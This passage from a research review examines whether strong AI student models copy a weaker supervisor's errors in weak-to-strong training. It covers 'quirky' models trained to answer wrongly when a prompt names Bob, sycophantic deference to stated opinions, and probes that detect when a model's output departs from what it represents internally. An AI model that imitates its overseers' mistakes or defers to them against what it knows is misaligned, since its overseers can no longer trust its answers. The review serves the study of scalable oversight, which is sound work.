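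This problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues took 130 models from a public leaderboard, grouped them into five bands by accuracy on two sets of difficult questions, and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models that had been through instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

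All of this evidence is correlational, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge. To show that similarity *causes* a judge's favouritism or a student's smaller gain, researchers would have to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that. Goel and colleagues also had to measure similarity on multiple-choice questions, while much of the work that most needs oversight is long, free-text answers.

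### Changing the supervisor

A student copies an error when it gives a wrong answer *because* its supervisor gave it. The direct way to test this is to change what the supervisor believes or how it labels, keep everything else the same, and see whether the student's answer changes to match.

The easiest version changes only the prompt. Sharma and colleagues did this by comparing a model's answers with and without a user's mistaken suggestion. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) contains several prompt additions suited to this kind of comparison. In one, the user fondly remembers learning at school that the answer was a particular option. In another, the user has to explain to their boss why the answer is that option, and will be fired if they can't. The paper uses these additions to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its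 answers, but they would work equally well for measuring deference. Like any test that changes only the prompt, they would miss errors that a student learned from its training labels.

To control both effects, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make mistakes tied to a name. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The training labels were correct when the prompt mentioned Alice and followed a plausible but mistaken rule when it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. An experimenter can then give the model the same sum under either name. If the answer changes with the name, the model has learned to associate the errors with Bob.

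This design also helps test whether the student represented the right answer internally when it copied an error, which error agreement doesn't show. Mallen and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts. They then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, using items where Alice and Bob disagree. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between Bob's answers and the truth. The models had therefore kept a usable representation of the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one. But they had also been trained on the correct labels, under Alice's name. A student trained only on its supervisor's labels might not represent the truth so clearly.

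Changing the labels tests more directly whether training causes copying. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor but different mistakes. In one set they flipped the labels of random items. In others they flipped the labels of the longest items, the shortest items, or the items that the ceiling student was least sure about. Every set has the same items and the same number of wrong labels, so if a student does worse after training on one set than on another, the pattern of the errors is responsible.

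The random set provides the control that excess error agreement lacked. Suppose a third copy of the model in the 1,000-item example trains on labels that are also 70% correct but have random errors, and it repeats 80 of the original supervisor's 300 mistakes on the test items. The ceiling student repeated 65, so general damage from bad labels could account for 15 of the 115 excess errors. The other 100 depend on the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

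Even this doesn't quite prove that the student learned the pattern in the supervisor's errors. A real supervisor's errors cluster on certain kinds of item, and a student that sees mostly wrong labels for those items has little chance to learn how to judge them. Random errors don't create this problem, because most labels for every kind of item are still right. An experimenter could check by training another copy of the model only on the items that the supervisor labelled correctly. This copy would see few examples of the difficult items, but none with wrong labels. If it did much better on those items than the original student, the wrong labels had taught the student something false, as well as leaving it short of good examples.

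The timing of a student's errors can also suggest copying. Burns and colleagues found that students' accuracy against the ground truth sometimes rose early in training and then fell as training continued to push them towards the supervisor's labels. If a student gets an item right early on but wrong later, and the supervisor also gets it wrong, the student has probably learned the error from the labels.

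### Measuring without the correct answers

Error copying appears to have no standard measure, and no dedicated measure seems to have been widely adopted in 2025 or 2026. Error agreement comes closest, but different studies calculate different things.

Most measures need ground truth. PGR needs it for all three accuracies. Error agreement and its excess need it to identify the supervisor's mistakes, and CAPA needs it for the chance correction, though not for the observed agreement. The test set must also include items the supervisor gets wrong, because on the others a perfect imitator looks just like an honest model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls such an imitator an *evaluation simulator*, a version of the human simulator whose evaluator need not be a person.

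Raw agreement needs no correct answers, and some theoretical work uses its opposite, the *misfit* between a student and its supervisor's labels, to estimate how much the student has gained. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic inequality as

student error ≤ supervisor error − (misfit − ε)

where ε is a remainder that has to be small for the estimate to be useful. The 1,000-item example shows what can go wrong, if one simply counts errors in place of the losses used in the theory. The student disagrees with its supervisor on 155 items. If it were right every time, it would have cut the supervisor's 300 errors to 145. In fact 35 of its disagreements are new mistakes, and it makes 215 errors. Without ground truth nobody can tell which of the 155 disagreements are the mistakes.

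Causal tests have the advantage that they can measure copying without an answer key. Suppose that two supervisors label the same yes-or-no items, and that two copies of one model, the students, each train on a different supervisor's labels. Wherever the supervisors disagree, one of them is wrong. If each student agrees with its own supervisor on such an item, one student has given its supervisor's wrong answer, and the only planned difference between the students is the labels they trained on. Repeating both training runs would show how often students trained on the same labels disagree by chance, and the experimenter can attribute any disagreement above that rate to copying.

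This test can't detect mistakes that both supervisors make. Two people who share a misconception will give the same wrong label, and both students may learn it without disagreeing. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a simple class of students, unlabelled data is not enough to determine how much a supervisor is worth to a student, partly because disagreements between supervisors don't reveal the errors they share. To find those errors, an experimenter needs at least some correct answers from another source.

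## How much do strong students copy a weaker model's errors?

Most of the evidence builds on the weak-to-strong study by Burns and colleagues, which OpenAI released in December 2023. In that study, the strong students repeated many of their supervisors' mistakes and corrected many others, and the proportion of each depended heavily on the task.

GPT-4 was the largest student. The study's headline results use a "GPT-2-level" supervisor, which means a small model with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4, and not GPT-2 itself. All the students came straight from pretraining. The results below are for plain fine-tuning, in which the student trains on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and nothing steers it away from the supervisor's mistakes. (Burns and colleagues also tried remedies, such as rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers or passing labels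 up through models of intermediate size, and each helped on some tasks.)

### Recovery on three kinds of task

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About 50% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some closely matched pairs | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

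On the language tasks, students almost always beat their supervisors. PGR stayed above 20% even when the student had many orders of magnitude more pretraining compute than the supervisor, and it rose with the size of either model. The 50% in the table is a typical figure, but for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR across tasks was about 25%.

For the chess puzzles, each student trained on 50,000 positions labeled with its supervisor's preferred moves. Students a little larger than their supervisors did well, but for a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of their performance gap. Some students with much weaker supervisors did worse on the puzzles than the same models without fine-tuning. These models had seen many games between strong players during pretraining, and the weak labels apparently taught them to play below their ability.

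Results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Recovery was poor even when the supervisor was close to the student in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They did not establish why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks. One possible reason is that the "correct" answer is whichever response a rater preferred, and a student may not represent those preferences clearly enough to correct for errors in the supervisor's labels.

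### Signs of copying

Changes in a student's accuracy during training give a better clue to copying than low recovery, which isn't evidence of copying on its own. On the reward modelling task, students much larger than their supervisors became more accurate at first and then less accurate, well before the end of the first *epoch* (one full pass through the training data). When student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy usually kept rising.

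These students had not yet seen any example twice, so they weren't overfitting in the ordinary sense of memorising repeated examples. They were learning something that held across examples, and it improved their match with the labels while making them less accurate. The most obvious candidate is the pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, but fine-tuning on poor labels might also degrade useful things the model learned in pretraining.

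To estimate how much copying errors hurts performance, Burns and colleagues found the point in training when each student was most accurate against the answer key. Stopping there would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Developers can't do this without the correct answers, but they can stop when the student best matches the supervisor's labels on held-out items. Stopping at the ideal point still gave a PGR about 10 points higher than stopping this way. These figures may be slightly too high, because the best of many noisy measurements is often high partly by chance.

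On reward modelling, stopping training at the ideal point added only about 5 points. A student with a PGR of 10% falls 90 points short of full recovery, so the late decline explains very little of that shortfall. The student may have copied errors from the beginning, which no choice of stopping point could prevent, or it may have learned too little about the task from the weak labels.

The other sign of copying is that the student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues often saw this, on all three kinds of task and at every model size.

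Students that copied errors could still encode the right answers internally. On a subset of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on ground truth to predict the answer from the student's final activations. Before any fine-tuning, the probes averaged 72% accuracy. After the student was fine-tuned on the weak model's labels, new probes averaged 78%, clearly better than the student's own answers and not far below the 82% of models fine-tuned on ground truth. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to recover from the activations, even though the student's own answers repeated some of the errors.

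### Why did larger students agree less with the errors?

Li and Cai write that, under existing theory, a student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. A larger student can usually represent more, so one might expect it to inherit more of the error.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisor less often, and that agreement fell most steeply on the items the supervisor got wrong. They saw the same trend when they measured the student's loss on the supervisor's labels instead of counting matching answers. On chess and reward modelling, overall agreement also fell as student size increased.

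They tentatively suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. They cite earlier work on *distillation*, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, where students matched their teachers surprisingly badly despite having enough capacity. A related idea is that the task is more *salient* to a larger model, so a little training is enough to bring out the right answer.

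Another, less interesting explanation is that larger models get more of the hard items right whatever labels they train on, which alone lowers their agreement with a weak supervisor's errors. Suppose a small student repeats 70% of its supervisor's errors, and a copy of it trained on ground truth makes 50% of the same errors. A large student repeats 55%, and its ground-truth copy makes 20%. The weak labels then account for 20 points (70 − 50) of the small student's error agreement and 35 points (55 − 20) of the large student's, even though the large student repeats fewer errors. Without this subtraction, the decline in shared errors doesn't show that weak labels do less harm to larger students.

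On the language tasks, PGR rose with student size, meaning that larger students closed a larger share of the gap. This supports the more hopeful reading, but their gap was also wider, so they could still have made more avoidable errors. The chess results are harder to reconcile with that reading. With the smallest supervisors, larger students agreed less with the supervisor but were hardly any more accurate, so some of their extra disagreements must have replaced a correct move with a wrong one, or one wrong move with another.

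The amount of training data may matter more than any of this. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on the weak labels should end in perfect imitation. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports results that fit this expectation. In its experiments, students learned to match a teacher's predictions on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Students larger than their teacher could outperform it only when the data was limited. With enough data, their loss rose again and eventually matched the teacher's.

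*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a similar convergence in much smaller models. A 70-million-parameter supervisor from the open Pythia family labelled data for students with up to a billion parameters. The students' accuracy approached the supervisor's, and so did their calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The paper's explanation is that a strong model may closely mimic its supervisor if it overfits to weak supervision.

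So the size trend may hold only for short fine-tuning runs. People produce labels slowly, so for many tasks human supervision would provide only enough data for short runs. A supervising model can label as much data as a developer will pay for, and a student trained on millions of these labels is much more likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

### Had the students already seen the answers?

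The students may have done well partly because their pretraining text already contained answers to such tasks, which Burns and colleagues call *pretraining leakage*. For example, they think the text is highly likely to have included simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of the datasets. A student that saw the answer in pretraining needs only a hint about what the task is, and weak labels can provide that hint even if many of them are wrong.

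Their own prompting tests give the worry some support. On seven of the language tasks, they gave the models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Small models did poorly, but the largest were competitive on many tasks with models fine-tuned on ground truth. Accuracy fell when the labels came from a weak supervisor instead. Even so, the largest students clearly needed very little instruction, since they did as well from a few weakly labelled examples as from fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better.

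Leakage could also explain why larger students copy fewer of their supervisors' errors. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so they would have more correct answers to draw on when a supervisor is wrong. If so, the trend might disappear on questions whose answers don't appear in any human text.

Burns and colleagues tested weak-to-strong learning without this kind of leakage, using image classifiers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of ImageNet images correctly. The students were linear classifiers that used features from two newer vision models, both pretrained only on unlabeled images. Trained on AlexNet's labels, one student reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%.

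Students can therefore surpass a weak supervisor even if they never saw a label in pretraining. But the stronger vision model had the lower PGR (about 42%, against 58%) and finished 10.7 points below its ceiling, while the weaker one finished 3 points below its own. On the language tasks, by contrast, PGR rose with the strength of the student. Two students are far too few to establish a trend, and Burns and colleagues offer the experiment only as a proof of concept.

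### Results from newer, open models

The original study used OpenAI's models, so other researchers have had to use models whose weights anyone can download. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on the original language datasets and a few others. Every model was nearly perfect on four of the 25 datasets, which left no gap for the student to close. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

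EleutherAI's experiment is a solid replication of the basic result. The two models come from different developers (Alibaba and Meta), so the gains don't depend on supervisor and student sharing a model family and its pretraining data. EleutherAI's default loss included an extra term meant to discourage copying, but the ordinary loss worked about as well. The experiment used only one pair of models, so it can't test whether larger students copy less.

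Goel and colleagues couldn't test the size trend either, because their students were all about the same size. They noticed that the students reverted to their original leanings more often on new items than on training items, which is consistent with students only partially learning their supervisors' labels in a short fine-tuning run.

The most demanding recent test concerns reward models, where the original results were weakest. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student that learns preferences from a weak supervisor does well only on the kind of data it trained on. They used three datasets that compare responses by helpfulness and three that compare them by harmlessness. They trained each student on one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and the other two of the same kind. They did this with two pairs of models, Llama (1 billion parameters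 supervising 8 billion) and Qwen3 (1.7 billion supervising 8 billion), and averaged the results over three training runs.

All six Llama students beat their supervisors on the dataset they trained on, but only three of the six Qwen students did. Two of the others fell short by about half a percentage point or less. The third, trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, scored 72.7% against its supervisor's 75.7%, although the same 8-billion-parameter model reached 79.2% when trained on correct labels. The original claim that strong students consistently outperform their supervisors therefore did not replicate.

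The Llama students often recovered much more than the 10% in the original study, and several beat their ceilings. PGR is unreliable here because most supervisors were within a few points of the ceiling. The Llama and Qwen pairs were also much closer in size than OpenAI's widest pairings, and the Llama models were "Instruct" versions that had probably already learned a lot about human preferences.

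Changing the dataset did far more damage. The table shows Llama models choosing the better of two responses, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, 1B | Correct, from HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Student, 8B | Supervisor's, on HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| Ceiling student, 8B | Correct, from HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% |
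| Comparison model, 8B | Correct, from Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% |

The student does reasonably well on HelpSteer3 but is barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. The weak labels explain only part of the poor result on Anthropic Helpful, where the student scores 18.2 points below the model trained on that dataset's correct labels. The ceiling student, which never saw a weak label, scores 11.6 points below that model, so the supervisor's labels account for the remaining 6.6 points.

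This was one of the worse cases. Across all combinations, plain students scored 6.4 points below a model trained on correct labels from the new dataset. About 5.2 of those points came from the change of dataset and only 1.15 from the weak labels. On the original dataset, weak labels lowered scores by about 1.0 point, so their average effect hardly grew when the data changed. The students also beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on new datasets, by an average of about 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on the original dataset.

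Le and colleagues warn that good scores on familiar data can hide failures elsewhere, and their accuracy results support this. But the study is fairly reassuring about error copying. Most of the failure would have happened even with a perfect supervisor, because the datasets use different standards for what makes a response better. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and another helpfulness dataset takes its preferences from GPT-4's ratings instead of people's.

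Le and colleagues suspect that the remaining loss arises because training on weak labels shifts the student's internal representations towards features specific to one dataset. When they penalised the student for moving too far from its pretrained representations, the average loss from weak labels on new datasets fell from 1.15 points to 0.23. We would expect this if plain fine-tuning had overwritten something useful, but the penalty could also work by making the supervisor's mistakes harder to learn. Comparing the students' errors with their supervisors', item by item, would help distinguish these explanations.

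## What happens when the supervisor's errors are easy to predict?

In the standard weak-to-strong experiments, the students were unlikely to be good at predicting their supervisors' errors, whereas future models will probably be good at predicting what people think and say. Burns and colleagues call this difference *imitation saliency*, because a feature is salient to a model that already represents it clearly. Larger students copied fewer errors in the experiments, but this might not hold under human supervision, because a larger model is likely to be better at both the task and predicting people.

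Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two strong models that are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating a weak supervisor's labels will learn less well from that supervisor. They tested this in an appendix to their study by making their supervisors' errors easier or harder to predict.

### When the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly

The simplest experiment used linear classifiers. For each science question in the SciQ dataset, Burns and colleagues recorded the internal activations of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family as a long list of numbers. The supervisor was a classifier that used only the first *k* numbers, and the student was a classifier that used more of them. The student could therefore match its supervisor perfectly by giving every extra number a weight of zero.

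The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the students. The students ended up hardly more accurate than their supervisors, and their answers matched the supervisors' labels much more often than those labels were correct. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

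For each supervisor, Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped some at random, so that the new labels were only as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels. No combination of features could predict which labels were wrong, so the errors largely averaged out.

A third version combined the two kinds of error. The supervisor used 300 features, and the experimenters added random noise to its labels. The student, which could use every feature, recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise. For example, if the supervisor was right 80% of the time and the noise lowered the accuracy of its labels to 70%, the student would reach about 80%, having removed the noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

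This setting favours copying about as much as an experiment can, because the supervisor's judgement is built from a subset of the student's own features. A large language model doesn't contain a smaller one in this way, but it may contain a fairly good model of the people who label its data.

### Six kinds of label at the same error rate

Burns and colleagues next returned to fine-tuning and their language tasks. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary weak supervisor's labels with the altered sets mentioned earlier. Those sets had the same share of errors, but the errors were on random items, the longest items, the shortest items, or the items that the ceiling model was least sure about. A sixth set, with the same share of errors, was wrong on the items that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence.

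The students' PGR varied widely between these sets, but a developer could not have distinguished the sets by the supervisor's accuracy alone. Li and Cai give a similar theoretical example in which supervisors have the same average squared error, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in another.

The pattern of errors also affected the course of training. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved for a while and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the errors fell on the longest items, students began to learn them much sooner. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. One would expect this order if students learn the easiest patterns first, because length is very easy to detect, a small model's confusions are harder to work out, and random flips have no pattern.

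Labels with random errors are not a good model of human supervision. Burns and colleagues note that random noise is very unlike the errors people would make, and that it is trivial to choose errors from which students generalise well. Adding noise to a real supervisor's labels doesn't make its errors harmless either. When Burns and colleagues tried this, students matched the original labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

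The strangest errors are on the items that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence. These errors also follow a short rule, which is to work out the answer and reverse it whenever confidence is high. The student already has what it needs to apply this rule, though one might expect it to resist bad labels on items it knows so well. So how easy an error is to predict depends on what the student knows, and a more capable student may be able to predict errors that would look random to a weaker one.

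### When the prompt contains the supervisor's verdict

In the most extreme experiment, the variant mentioned earlier, every prompt included the label the student was trained on. It was worded as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", or the same with "incorrect". Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with the ordinary loss and again with a *confidence loss*, which adds a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the label.

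| Average PGR | Original prompts | Supervisor's verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

In the earlier example, the supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 items right and the ceiling model gets 900. With the original prompts, a student would get about 740 right using the ordinary loss and about 860 using the confidence loss. With the verdict in the prompt, it would get about 700 and 709. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, which the average doesn't show, but on most it did not stop the student from simply repeating the verdict in the prompt.

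The added sentence has the same form as the tentative opinions in Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test. But they tested fully trained assistants, so their result shows how much those assistants defer to a user by default, whereas the students in this experiment had learned from thousands of examples in which the stated opinion always matched the label.

We should therefore expect a PGR near zero. This result shows that being able to do a task does little to stop a student from copying its supervisor's errors once copying is easy enough, but it doesn't show that strong models are naturally deferential. The same models, with the same supervisor's labels, had recovered a fifth of the gap when they had to work out the supervisor's errors for themselves.

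Real overseers seldom write their verdict into the prompt. A student has to predict what a rater would say, and it will sometimes be wrong, so copying would not match the labels perfectly. Human supervision probably falls between the original experiment, where students had little information about their supervisor's errors, and this one, where every verdict was in the prompt. The closest everyday case to this experiment is a chatbot user who states a view and then rates the reply. That view is a strong clue to the rating, but an imperfect one because some users reward a good correction.

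The result also doesn't show whether the students lost the knowledge they need to judge the items or only stopped using it. A student that has learned to repeat an opinion might still judge the items well when the prompt contains no opinion. Testing the students on prompts that omit the opinion, or give the opposite one, would distinguish the two cases.

### Does the truth stay readable inside the model?

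The "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues come close to such a test, because changing one name in the prompt switches their errors off. They learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob thinks that a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words, and that an answer to a science question is right if it appears in the accompanying passage.

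The probes described earlier recovered 89% of the gap between Bob's answers and the truth, but they were trained on Alice's questions of every difficulty. A developer would face a harder problem, because people can usually check only the easier questions. Mallen and colleagues therefore trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own labels reached an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts reached 0.87. More capable models tended to give better results.

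The remaining loss arose mainly because the truth was hard to find in the activations. A probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's questions recovered 98% of the gap. So the activations contained almost as much information about the right answer when the models answered as Bob as when they answered as Alice.

A language model processes text in a sequence of layers. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output, including Bob's mistakes. A developer can't see this from Alice's prompts, because the correct answer and the model's output are the same there, so a probe can fit them equally well by reading either. This is the same problem as telling a direct translator from a human simulator, though a linear probe is a far simpler model, with just one weight for each activation it reads. Mallen and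 colleagues dealt with it by using the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer.

They also built a detector that flags when a model may not be tracking the truth, using only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal behaviour. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.95. The detector may partly be picking up Bob's name, since it did better than chance even on datasets where the models behaved much the same under both names.

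Mallen and colleagues report that the models had difficulty learning some of Bob's mistaken rules. In one, Bob thinks that a city is the capital if it is the largest in its region. In another, he accepts any author with the right first name. Both rules fit in a sentence, but a model needs to know the populations of many cities to apply the first, and who wrote each book to apply the second. An error with a short description is easy to copy only if the student has the knowledge needed to reproduce it.

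Quirky models are a favourable case for probing, since they also trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues probed students trained only on a weak model's labels, and compared the results to earlier work on image classifiers that gave biased answers but still represented the right ones clearly. Probes can also pick up a property that merely accompanies truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that several methods lose accuracy when another feature is highly salient, and suggests that sycophancy may be such a feature. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds training examples in which the prompt demands the wrong answer, to make probes rely less on how likely a sentence is or whether it follows instructions.

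### Spurious correlations

Supervisors can pick up predictable errors from their own training data. Most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can do well by using the background, but it will then fail on a cow in the desert. The background is a *spurious correlation*, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it.

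*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* tests what students learn from such supervisors on four image datasets, each with a small minority of images that break the usual pattern. When the supervisor and student trained on equally imbalanced images, the student beat the supervisor on all four datasets. But the student's advantage shrank as the experimenters added more minority images for the supervisor to label.

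The paper's theory suggests why. Let *a* be the minority share in the supervisor's training data, *b* the share in the student's data and *t* the share in the test data. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, and the student has plenty of labels, the errors due to the spurious correlation are

supervisor: *c*(*t* − *a*)²  student: *c*(*b* − *a*)²

where *c* is the same constant in both. Suppose the supervisor trained on 10% minority images and the test set is balanced, so that the supervisor's error is 0.16*c*. A student whose data also has 10% minority images inherits none of this error. At 30% it inherits 0.04*c*, and at 50% the full 0.16*c*. A likely explanation is that a balanced dataset contains many more of the images that the supervisor labels badly, and so gives the student more of its errors to learn from.

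A student can even become more biased than its supervisor. If the supervisor is trained on 40% minority images and the student on 10%, the supervisor's error is 0.01*c* and the student's is 0.09*c*. Whether collecting more varied data for a student is safe or harmful therefore depends on the supervisor's training data.

As a remedy, the paper also tests retraining the student on the items where it is most confident, using a loss that is more tolerant of wrong labels. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on language tasks, without selecting confident items, and found no improvement. The image experiments trained only a final layer on fixed features, so the results may not carry over to language models, whose fine-tuning usually changes the features too.

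### How well do models predict human mistakes?

If models can easily predict human supervisors' errors, the experiments with trivial imitation are a better guide to the future than the original ones. Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is an ambitious attempt to predict human behaviour. It is a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. The *Nature* version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), describes training data of over 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

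Centaur also predicts poor choices. In the "two-step task", a first choice leads, with some randomness, to a second one that may bring a reward. The best strategy accounts for where each first choice usually leads, but many people simply repeat whatever was last followed by a reward. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur reproduces the mix of strategies found among people, including how many rely on the worse one. Its predictions of individual choices are much less precise, with an average loss of 0.51 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 60% for the participant's actual choice.

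Critics argue that Centaur explains little about the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) finds its success unsurprising because the model was trained on data that captures the statistical regularities in people's responses. This may be a serious objection to Centaur as cognitive science, but it doesn't reduce the concern about oversight. A student model can copy its supervisor just by predicting the supervisor's answers, and labels from human raters contain similar regularities.

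Models seem less good at predicting which exam questions people find difficult. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were no better at this. The models agreed with each other more than with the human results, and asking them to play a weaker student didn't reliably help. Questions that people found hard were often trivial for the models. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), the best model's ratings scored 0.578 for agreement with the measured difficulty, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

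Predicting how many people will fail a question is different from predicting which wrong answer they will give. *What Don't You Understand?* (2026) used language models to identify the misconceptions behind topics that biomedical students had found hard, and experts rated 93.8% of the results "Excellent". Exam results had already shown which topics were hard, so the models had to explain the students' difficulties rather than predict them. But a student model in training is in a similar position, since it has the supervisor's labels to learn from.

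The same difference may explain why Centaur does so much better than the models that rated exam questions. Centaur was trained on millions of human choices, while the difficulty studies mostly relied on prompting. A model that predicts people poorly when prompted may predict them well after fine-tuning on their judgements, which is how a student is trained. The exam results are therefore weak evidence that human errors would be hard to copy.

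Language models also make some human-like mistakes without copying them from a supervisor. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reports that their reasoning errors fall into categories much as people's do, although the order of the problems affects models less than people. Already making a similar mistake could make it easier for a model to learn the supervisor's version.

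Direct tests with human supervisors are rare. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a small experiment with adults, who guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right about 60% of the time on the test items, while a model given correct labels reached 80%. The model scored lower when prompted with the human labels, but only 53.8% of those labels were correct, so they may simply have given it too little information about the task. Finding out whether it had learned the annotators' mistakes would require checking whether it repeated their wrong guesses on the same pairs.

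## What does mathematical theory say about which errors are passed on?

Suppose a supervisor scores handwritten essays, and a student model learns from the scores but reads only typed transcripts. If the supervisor gives extra points for length, the student can learn to do the same. If the supervisor also gives extra points for neat handwriting, those points look like random variation to the student, so they average out and the student doesn't learn that bias.

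Suppose half the essays are long and half are neat, and handwriting is unrelated to anything in the text. Supervisor X adds 1 point for a long essay and takes off 1 for a short one, then adds 2 for neat handwriting and takes off 2 for messy handwriting. Supervisor Y uses 2 points for length and 1 for handwriting. Their scores are otherwise correct. Each supervisor trains a student that has plenty of data and could learn the true scores from accurate labels.

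| Essay | Supervisor X's error | Student X's error | Supervisor Y's error | Student Y's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, neat | +3 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| Short, neat | +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Long, messy | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Short, messy | −3 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Average squared error | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Supervisors X and Y are equally accurate and make errors of the same sizes equally often. Each has 5 units of squared error, but only the part that depends on the text is passed on to the student, which is 1 unit for X and 4 units for Y.

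An inherited error can also look different in the student. Supervisor X scores short, neat essays 1 point too high, and its student scores them 1 point too low. Comparing their errors essay by essay would miss the length bias the student learned.

### The part of an error that a student inherits

Li and Cai give the general rule for squared loss. Let *f* be the true score and *e* the supervisor's error, so that the labels are *f* + *e*, and write ‖*h*‖² for the average of *h*² over all items. The student is a *projection*, which means that it learns whichever function it can represent comes closest to the labels. *P* stands for this operation, which keeps what the student can represent and removes the rest. The student learns *P*(*f* + *e*), so its error is

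*P*(*f* + *e*) − *f* = *Pe* − (*f* − *Pf*)

The student can represent *Pe*, while *f* − *Pf* is the part of the truth that it can't represent. In a projection these two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

student error = *A* + ‖*Pe*‖²

where *A* = ‖*f* − *Pf*‖² is the error that the student would have after training on correct labels.

The supervisor's error is ‖*Pe*‖² + ‖*e* − *Pe*‖², the inherited part plus the dropped part. The student therefore beats its supervisor exactly when the dropped part is larger than *A*. In the essay example *A* is 0, so both students beat the supervisor. If *A* were 2, perhaps because neat handwriting deserved some credit, the students' errors would be 3 and 6, the figures from Li and Cai's example above, and student Y would do worse than its supervisor.

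The most accurate supervisor may not be the best one to learn from, because the student copies only the errors it can represent. A student does better with a supervisor whose error is 10, if it can represent only 0.5 of that, than with one whose error is 2, if it can represent all of it. Li and Cai also prove that when several supervisors' labels are mixed, choosing the mix based on the supervisors' own errors can make the student's avoidable error arbitrarily many times larger than it needs to be.

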